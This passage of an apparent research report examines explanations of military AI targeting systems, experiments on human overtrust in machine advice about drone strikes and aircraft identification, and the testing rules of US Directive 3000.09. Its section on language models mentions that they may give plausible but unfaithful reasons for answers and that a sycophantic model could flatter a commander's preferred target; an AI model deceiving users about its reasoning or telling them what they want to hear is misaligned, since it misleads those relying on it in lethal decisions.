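Twenty-two students who had played such games then tried to understand an agent. Eleven saw the tree, and the other 11 saw a model-free agent's explanation, which contained no predictions. The researchers counted how many of the students' remarks about the agent's reasoning drew on the explanation.

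| Type of remark | Model-free group | Model-based group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people in the model-based group made at least one such remark, compared with five in the other group. This suggests that people used the tree. But the tree also gave them more to talk about, and the counts do not show how many remarks were right.

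### A review procedure borrowed from the Army

The team saw that these participants had to both understand the agent and invent a method for doing so. The team adapted the after-action review, a method the US Army developed in the mid-1970s for learning from exercises, into a seven-step process for AI.

1. A facilitator describes the domain.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For one decision, the facilitator goes over what should have happened.
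4. The person assessing the agent identifies what did happen.
5. She describes why it happened.
6. She writes down what she has learned from this decision.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for the other decisions, she draws lessons from all of them together.

In the simple first version, eleven people, one at a time, looked at pre-drawn explanations and answered the questions on index cards after every third decision in a game of 22 decisions. Before each set of three decisions, they wrote what they thought should happen. They talked mostly about what the agent could do when asked what should happen next, and about how to get a better result when asked what they would change.

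The team then ran a controlled test over video calls with experienced players who knew nothing about machine learning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. They had to find 10 naturally occurring flaws in the agent's reasoning. People who followed the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

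People could have filed more reports by guessing more, so the researchers also measured recall, the share of the 10 flaws that a person found, and precision, the share of that person's reports that described real flaws. Guessing usually raises recall but lowers precision, and both were significantly higher with the procedure. Dodge and colleagues suspect that making people predict the agent's action before seeing it helped, because they had to think about the right move instead of just going along with the agent, but they did not test this step separately.

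This is some of the best evidence from the programme, because it measures whether people found real errors. It also suggests that much of the benefit of an explanation depends on what people do with it, which fits the team's conclusion that explaining AI is a form of education. The players commanded simulated armies, but nobody was in danger and they had plenty of time to study each decision. The result would probably carry over to an officer who reviews a drone's simulated missions before deciding where to use it. It is only weak evidence about an officer with 30 seconds to judge one target. Finding errors also requires knowing what the agent should have done, which is easier in a game with a score than in a village full of trucks.

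### Convincing explanations that are wrong about the model

All of this assumes that the explanation is true. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes, and argues that explanations produced after the fact are often unfaithful.

One slide in Gunning's 2017 presentation contained a generated explanation that a bird was a downy woodpecker because it was black and white with a red spot on its crown. A birdwatcher would accept that reason. But Gunning and Aha describe the possibility of training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features that the first network used to classify the image. The second network could learn from human captions to mention the red spot, even if the classifier had relied on the tree bark behind the bird. The explanation would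 describe the bird correctly but misstate how the classifier identified it, and the more expert it sounded, the less likely anyone would be to check it.

The basic test of an explanation is to change the feature it mentions. If researchers paint out the red spot and the score stays the same, the spot probably was not the reason, though another feature may have compensated for its loss. Researchers should also change something the explanation leaves out. If the score drops sharply when they replace the bark with plain sky, the explanation omitted something important. Edited images can cause a classifier to make errors simply because they look odd, so a good test uses changes that could occur naturally.

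*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) applied this reasoning to agents that play Atari video games. Jensen belonged to the Charles River team. The paper found that people who explained agents with saliency maps often made subjective claims that no evidence could disprove. For example, someone sees a bright patch around the ball and writes that the agent is tracking the ball. Atrey and colleagues turned such claims into predictions about what the agent would do if the game were different, then tested them for three types of map. They concluded that saliency maps are better for generating hypotheses than for explaining behaviour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. Neither paper concerns a military task.

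A surrogate, the simple model that engineers fit to a complex one, needs a different test. Engineers usually measure how often the two models agree, but overall agreement can be misleading. The earlier launcher classifier flagged 198 of 10,000 vehicles. A surrogate that never flagged anything would agree with it on the other 9,802, or 98% of the time, but would explain none of the alarms. Engineers therefore need to measure agreement separately on the alarms, and especially on the difficult cases.

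Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that a completely faithful explanation of a black box is impossible, because it would be the model itself. This seems right for complete explanations, but a partial one can still be accurate. "Covering the tube lowered the score by 0.55" is true and useful, even though it leaves out nearly everything the classifier does.

A faithful explanation can also fail because of the person reading it. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) distinguishes system-specific failures from user-specific ones. A more faithful method would not help an operator who misreads an accurate saliency map by taking a bright patch over a tube as proof that the tube is a weapon.

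### Language models that give their own reasons

A large language model can justify almost any answer in fluent prose, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanation. The justification is another output of the model, and it can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. The same doubt applies to chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Afroogh and colleagues mention it among the looser things people call explanations.

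Suppose an intelligence officer gives a model 12 reports and asks which site most likely hides a launcher. The model picks site 7 and cites fresh tyre tracks. To test that reason, she could delete the tracks from the report and ask again. She could also shuffle the reports, since their order should not matter and the model did not cite it as a reason. If the model picks site 7 only when that site's report comes first, the stated reason was at best incomplete. She would need to repeat each version several times, because these models can give different answers to the same question.

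Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out how a network's components, such as individual neurons, combine to carry out a procedure. The Raytheon team did an early version of this with image networks, matching neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars so that the system could output an explanation, for example that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Researchers can test whether such a component matters by suppressing it and seeing if the answer changes. This avoids relying on the model's own explanations, but Afroogh and colleagues note that the resulting account may be complex. It would probably be more useful to an engineer investigating a fault than to an officer reading a target list.

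Afroogh and colleagues discuss neural networks and language models in general, so their criticisms are a reason to test military systems but do not show how those systems perform. Two recent works are closer to the military case, although both offer expert judgement and no new experiments. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write from experience in the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. They report that even in object detection, which armies use to recognise targets, explanations often get worse when the data differ from the training data. Explanations may therefore be least dependable in the unfamiliar conditions where a crew most needs them. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, includes sycophancy and deception among the faults that testers should look for in his 2026 Lieber Institute essay on opaque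 AI and the law. A sycophantic model, which tells users what they want to hear, might supply good reasons for whichever target the commander already favoured.

### Whether a weapon has to be explainable

Because of these weaknesses, some scholars doubt that explanation is the right requirement. Afroogh and colleagues cite critics who call the field "in trouble" or even "dead". They also summarise Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most of the explanations were shallow. The least common kind, in which the user and the system interact and adapt, contributed most to understanding. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts verify the outputs of black boxes against established knowledge and real results.

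Verifying a system's output is clearly better than relying on an explanation of it when someone can do so in time. If a scout can walk down the road and look at the truck, a saliency map is unnecessary. But often there is no scout, and nobody can check a prediction in advance.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Nathan Wood argues that trust does not require transparency. Drawing on work by the psychologists Malle and Ullman, he divides trust into judgements of whether something is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Users could judge an opaque weapon capable and reliable if it worked as intended in a great many tests. They could arguably judge it ethical if it never attacked when the target was unclear or the expected civilian harm was high. He points out that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. He also thinks a wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation,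 because without one it is at least clear to users that they must judge for themselves.

Wood proposes that people who work with opaque systems should see themselves as similar to military dog handlers. A handler knows her dog's training, has worked with it for a long time, and can sense when something is wrong, even though she cannot read its mind. She is responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash. He does not reject explanation altogether, and he assumes that any system in use is predictable enough to meet the law's requirements.

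The comparison with dogs is good on responsibility, since nobody would accept "the dog decided" as an excuse, but it is less convincing on familiarity. People have learned over thousands of years to read the signs of a nervous dog, whereas a classifier may give no sign that it is making a mistake. A software update may also change the classifier's behaviour overnight without the operator noticing. Experience with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 made the Army confident in it, and that confidence proved misplaced in 2003.

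Boothby replies differently to the point about human minds. He accepts that people also make mistakes, but says others can identify, understand and learn from a person's error, whereas with AI it may not be possible to find out what went wrong in time, or ever. This is partly true, but investigators needed the ship's tapes to correct what the crew of the USS Vincennes told them. A full record of what the machine received and displayed may be more useful for learning from mistakes than an explanation from either the machine or the crew.

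Lindelauf and Meerveld want military AI to be easier to understand, and they see commercial secrecy as part of the problem. Companies keep their methods secret to protect their advantage, so an army may not know the assumptions built into its own software. One mission-planning technique they have studied relies on small changes in the inputs causing small changes in the outcome, which is dangerous to assume in a war where a bridge can be destroyed overnight. They suggest that companies let trusted government partners audit such systems under strict contracts, and that armed forces train enough of their own experts to do so. This seems a sensible requirement whoever is right about explanation. It would remove the secrecy, but an auditor with full access to a neural network would still have to work out what it has learned.

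Boothby raises a legal question that is still open: whether good test results are enough if nobody knows how a system produces them. The system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, which could later lead it to disastrous ones. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds where mistakes would be worse. He suggests that a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a 10 on a scale of 0 to 10. He also suggests that a commander may assume that a system issued by her state is lawful within its stated limits, whether it is an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. If so, the people who test and approve an opaque system bear most of the burden of understanding it.

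Those people can also make the best use of explanations. If a saliency map highlights the dirt track, a tester can photograph launchers on tarmac and ordinary trucks on dirt, run the classifier on both, and count the errors, without having to decide whether the map is faithful.

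## Experiments on trust in machine advice about whom to kill

A tester may have days to find out whether a classifier is relying on the launch tube or the dirt track, but an operator usually has to decide how far to trust the machine without knowing whether a particular alarm is correct. Psychologists, engineers and political scientists have studied this decision by asking people to identify a target, showing them a conflicting answer from a machine, and counting how often they change their minds.

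### A simulated drone strike with random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people decided whether to fire missiles from a drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde, meaning civilian allies. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had unlimited time to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and heard a robot's opinion. Then they answered and rated their confidence again, and either fired or withdrew, without being told whether they had been right.

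The robot agreed with the participant's first answer in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of what the photographs showed.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants were also told that enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe option. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decisions were theirs.

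In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with a life-size humanoid robot that had moving arms and an animated face. The robot was in the room for about half of them and projected on a screen for the rest. In the second, 423 Americans each worked online with one of three virtual robots: the same humanoid, a box with cameras that spoke the same lines, or the same box giving its verdicts only as text.

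| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

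The robot's appearance made little difference to whether people changed their answers, and its presence in the room had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, people switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the text-only box. The two talking robots also commented on people's choices and repeated any disagreement before the decision to fire. This social pressure probably explains little of the switching, since people switched nearly as often with the text-only box.

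Doubt seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People were also more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so advice to spare a target persuaded them more often than advice to attack one.

### What random advice should do to accuracy

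Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the advice is random, and they switch in a share *s* of disagreements, whether or not their first answer was right. There are only two possible answers, so switching makes a right answer wrong and a wrong answer right. When the advice disagrees, their accuracy becomes

0.7(1 − *s*) + 0.3*s* = 0.7 − 0.4*s*.

In the other half of the trials the advice agrees and their accuracy stays at 0.7, so the average over all trials is 0.7 − 0.2*s*. That is 70% for someone who never switches and 50%, the same as tossing a coin, for someone who always switches.

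The published falls in accuracy cover only disagreements, so they should be compared with the first formula. With the actual starting accuracy of 72.1% and a switching rate of 58.3%, that formula predicts a final accuracy of 46.3%, but the observed figure was 53.8%. People did better than predicted because they switched more often when their first answer was wrong. If their first answers were equally accurate in every kind of trial, they switched in about 72% of disagreements when they were initially wrong and 53% when they were initially right.

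The formula predicts 44.8% for the second experiment, but the observed figure was 41.3%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people in this experiment were also more willing to switch when they were wrong, which should have put the figure above the prediction. The published averages don't explain the gap, so the size of the fall is less certain than the switching rate.

Over all trials, including those in which the robot agreed, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment, to roughly 63%, and by about 12 points in the second, to roughly 53%. The paper reports falls about twice as large, 18.3 and 23.7 points, when the robot disagreed.

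### Whether it was foolish to follow the robot

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants did overestimate this robot. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who rated it higher relative to themselves switched more.

Switching was reasonable for participants who believed the robot was good at the task. If a person and a machine make independent errors and disagree about a two-way choice, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. The participants were mistaken about the robot's ability, but they had almost no way to find out. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed how often the robot disagreed. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 70% of the time in about 34% of trials. In about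 one in five sets of 12 trials, it would disagree at least six times.

The robot's warning that it could make mistakes was also vague, since it would be true even of a machine that errs once in a thousand cases. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people will assume a machine is competent when they don't know its track record, but weaker evidence that they would keep following it after learning that it was no better than chance.

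### Nine countries and the effect of knowing about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some partly hidden.

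In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomised all of this, along with whether the recommendation was correct.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. If the advice contradicted them about half the time and few people switched when it agreed with them, they changed their answer in a little under half of disagreements, less often than in Holbrook's experiments.

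The main finding is that when the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching varied with people's background in AI, an index that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

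This curve doesn't measure automation bias directly, because it counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Its high end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

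The comparison with Dunning–Kruger may not extend to people who work with AI regularly. RealKM (2025) describes two studies, with 240 and 452 participants, in which people used AI to solve logic problems from a law-school admission test. They did not show the usual pattern, in which weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves. However, they could question an AI at length about a written problem, which is very different from receiving a one-word verdict on an aircraft.

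With an AI adviser, people who got every practice round wrong later switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, since weaker performers have more to gain from advice. But average practice accuracy was only 53%, barely better than guessing, so most participants were poor stand-ins for trained aircraft spotters.

### West Point cadets and the advice they turned down

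Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers considered only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

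This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with 77% for the cadets, so they were nearly guessing and had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

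The opposite error, rejecting correct advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. It can be just as deadly, for instance when a crew ignores a correct warning that a target is a bus. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, writing that its Aegis system correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Fogarty report does not support that account, because people, not Aegis, labelled the aircraft.

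The experiment's results on this error are also hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, so the cadets' advantage disappeared. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total, and an AI advised them in about 44% of rounds, which would mean roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The reported total is 516, so it seems to include nearly all the trials in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed may have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

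The advice would have been correct in about half of the 516 trials, or 258, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these. If 77% of first answers were right, as in practice, only about 59 of the 258 needed correcting, and cadets corrected 29 of them. They followed wrong advice in 20 of the roughly 199 trials in which their first answer had been right, or about a tenth. On this rough estimate, cadets would have been quite good at telling correct advice from wrong, but would still have rejected about half of the correct advice they needed.

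### Decision aids for missiles and armed drones

In all these experiments, the machine recommended an answer. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied whether a machine should recommend one. The US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, some circling until a target appeared, and someone would have to choose which missile to send.

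In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 engineering students after about 90 minutes of training. Each student had a printed table of missiles and targets and picked a missile for a new target, once with the computer's ranking of the three best options and once without. For half the students, the scenario included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

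Students decided much faster with the ranking, which accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision time that remained after allowing for differences between students. Their answers were not significantly more accurate overall (*p* = 0.222). They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024), but this result needs confirmation because the test was designed for paired answers from the same people, and the comparison was apparently between different students.

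Cummings and Guerlain left recommendations out of the next prototype. The computer would still search for missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, a tedious task with fixed rules, but a person would choose among them. The Navy's TADMUS researchers had similarly built a display that showed evidence instead of giving instructions.

Cummings and Mitchell then ran a more demanding simulation, described in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, in which one person supervised four armed drones attacking air defences. The 12 participants included students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel. The software had four versions. The first listed the schedule as text, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The fourth gave the operator up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired the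 weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action.

Operators who had only a veto, an arrangement close to Patriot's automatic mode, showed signs of automation bias. Those who received suggestions became fixated on perfecting the schedule. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, and there were only about six sessions for each version, too few to estimate how common either problem was.

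### Tests of remedies for overtrust

One popular proposal is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the drone, aircraft and West Point experiments did this, but Holbrook's participants still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. Recording a judgement first is not enough by itself to prevent overtrust. It may still help, but the experiments didn't test this because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

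Telling people how well tested the machine is had mixed results. In the full nine-country sample, describing an AI as having had "extensive testing" made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch to its answer. Among the young, educated civilians in the West Point comparison, it made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%, for human and AI advisers together). But cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as these for both groups, so the ratio between the rates is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

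Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. In real life it would be, since a tested system is usually better. But in the experiment, well-tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong, so the description of an adviser's testing could not help anyone choose better. Showing the machine's confidence in each answer would not help either if the scores did not match how often it was right.

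Removing the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did, prevents people from copying it but also loses the time it would save. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show pilots the state of the aircraft rather than tell them what to do.

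A less drastic option is to delay the advice, or to give it only when the operator asks. Such measures push people to think before accepting an answer. Holbrook and colleagues report that measures of this kind reduced overtrust in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying them for lethal decisions but did not do so themselves. A planner choosing targets for the next day could easily spare two minutes to think first, but a missile crew could not.

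Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made people question the machine's output and check it independently. It also found that explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust. This fits the Oregon State team's results with a set review procedure.

There is also a plausible reason to train operators on machine errors. Another review that Kahn and colleagues cite, by Lyell and Coiera, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has never seen the machine fail has little reason to watch for failure. Trainers could give operators experience of failures by inserting deliberate errors into exercises, but not into live operations, where the errors could kill someone. The cadets' results don't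 show whether such training works, because nobody assigned some cadets to receive it and others to go without.

### When a person and a machine do better together

A fair test of any remedy has to count both kinds of error, as with the launcher alarms. Let *p* be the person's accuracy and *a* the machine's, with independent errors. If the person switches in a share *s* of disagreements without being able to tell good advice from bad, the pair's accuracy is

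*p* + (*a* − *p*)*s*.

With *a* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.7, this is the earlier 0.7 − 0.2*s*. If the machine is right 90% of the time, it becomes 0.7 + 0.2*s*, so the same willingness to switch now helps. The pair cannot do better than its more accurate member in either case.

To beat both, the person has to switch more often when the machine is right. Call her switching rate *g* when the machine is right and she is wrong, and *b* when it is wrong and she is right. The pair's accuracy is then

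*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)*g* − *p*(1 − *a*)*b*.

If the machine is right 90% of the time and the person alone is right 70% of the time, the person's accuracy with the machine's advice is 0.7 + 0.27*g* − 0.07*b*, where *g* is the share of good advice the person accepts and *b* is the share of bad advice. The rough estimates for the cadets, a *g* of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.1, give about 83%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. A person who accepted 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad would reach about 92%, which is better than either alone.

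Suppose a warning label cuts *b* from 0.6 to 0.3 but also cuts *g* from 0.7 to 0.5. In an experiment that measured only overtrust, the label would look like a success, because people followed bad advice half as often. But with the 90% machine, the pair's accuracy would fall from about 85% to 81%. With random advice, it would rise from about 60% to 67%. Whether the label helps therefore depends on how accurate the machine is, which weapons testers would have to determine.

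The experiments give little reason to assume that adding a person or a machine always helps. The Tomahawk aid did not significantly improve accuracy, and the icing aid helped only when it was right. RealKM notes that overreliance can make people with AI perform worse than people without it. The tests were small or artificial, and the formula treats all errors as equal. An army might accept a less accurate human-machine pair that killed fewer civilians, so it should count wrongful attacks separately from missed enemies.

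### From volunteers to trained crews

The rates in Holbrook's experiments, 58% and 67%, would probably not carry over to combat. The task was a memory test, and participants could not check their answers once the symbol had disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues say it bears no resemblance to real military procedures. A targeting team may be able to watch a building for another hour or ask for a second source. It may also have months of experience with the machine, although the team learns little from that experience if nobody finds out afterwards who was in the building.

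The tendency to rely on a machine when unsure seems much more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on ignorance or carelessness. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Patriot crews also believed false reports in 2003 despite their training.

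Danger may not make people more sceptical of a machine's guidance. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes earlier staged emergencies in which people followed robots away from marked exits and towards obvious danger, even after the robots had made plain mistakes. To study this further, the team built a virtual-reality simulation of a shooting on a university campus. A robot guide gets lost twice and then tries to lead the participant past nearby exits towards the gunman. Participants took the simulated crisis seriously, and the team was adding suits that deliver painful electrical stimulation to raise the stakes. These experiments are about escaping danger, which is different from deciding whether to kill someone.

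The volunteers in these experiments faced no inquiry if they were wrong. Responsibility for a real death might make an officer more careful, or it might make the officer more inclined to use the machine's recommendation as an excuse. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) treats this as a design issue, since interface designers can affect how responsible users feel.

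They also had no legal adviser. A lawyer who asks what else supports an identification could well expose a weak one, particularly if she can insist on waiting for another source.

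## Testing and approving weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict

Whether a machine's advice helps a crew depends on the machine's accuracy, so someone has to measure that accuracy before the crew relies on the advice. The main rules for American weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is the 2023 version.

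### How the directive changed after 2012

The 2023 rewrite of the directive mostly changed procedure and added no major new limits. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a set of ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need special approval, and a working group to support the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who presented the changes and a co-author of the nine-country aircraft experiment, told Breaking Defense that the approval requirements were the same. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons.

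The change in the definition of an unintended engagement can affect how many errors are counted in a test. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined it as a use of force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The 2023 definition covers any use of force against such people or objects. If a crew fires at a friendly aircraft and misses, the error arguably counts only under the 2023 definition.

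The directive has always exempted some armed or automatic systems. GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, lists the exemptions in the earlier text: cyber systems, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. The 2023 version keeps these, and Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems. The new version also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This addition may prove more important than the older exemptions, because a program that recommends targets might not count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

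CSIS made that argument because the directive was open to revision again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so a newer version may have replaced some of the 2023 requirements.

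### What the 2023 version requires

| Subject | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon finishes within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, with analysis of unexpected behaviour |
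| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off |
| Explanation | The relevant staff can inspect and explain the technology and its data sources |
| Training | Operators and commanders learn what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions |
| Senior review | Three senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three do so again before fielding |

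The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary responsible for research at the first and the under secretary responsible for acquisition at the second. At the first review, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan exists. At the second, they check the completed tests, the interface, the training, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

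Most weapons can avoid this review because it does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A weapon that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar would therefore be autonomous, while one that strikes a truck the operator has picked from a list would be semi-autonomous, even if software generated the list. The exemption thus depends heavily on the operator's choice. In Holbrook's drone experiments, people reversed their identification in most cases where a robot disagreed with them, so a person can formally select a target and contribute very little to the decision.

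A second exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment rather than people. Patriot in automatic mode would apparently qualify when it protects a base from missiles. The exemption makes sense because nobody can approve each shot against a salvo, but it means that a system with Patriot's record in 2003 might never reach the three officials. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests.

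Outsiders cannot observe the senior review, so it is hard to judge how well it works. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration.

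The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without any number, nobody can say how much testing is enough, but a single number for every weapon would make little sense, because a torpedo in the open ocean endangers fewer bystanders than a drone over a town.

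### What a run of successes can prove

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that people must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Statistics can show how much of that confidence a test provides.

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks with probability *p* each time it meets something it should leave alone. If the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no such error in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no errors can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean result would have been surprising. By convention, they call it surprising if its chance is below 5%, so the upper bound on *p* comes from

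(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The bound is therefore approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

To support a claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials with no errors. If they see one error, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and they need about 47,000. The 95% means that a weapon with an error rate at or above the bound would get through the test without an error at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the weapon is safe.

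An unreliable weapon can easily pass a smaller test. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, ten times the army's target, it would still complete 300 trials without an error about 74% of the time.

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. A weapon with that rate has a 63% chance of wrongly attacking at least one vehicle if it encounters 10,000 civilian vehicles. In the earlier Patriot calculation, a 95% chance of no wrongful shootdown during the 2003 war required an error rate of about 1 in 48 million. Testers would need about 144 million error-free trials to support a claim that the rate was that low, and they could not run that many with real aircraft.

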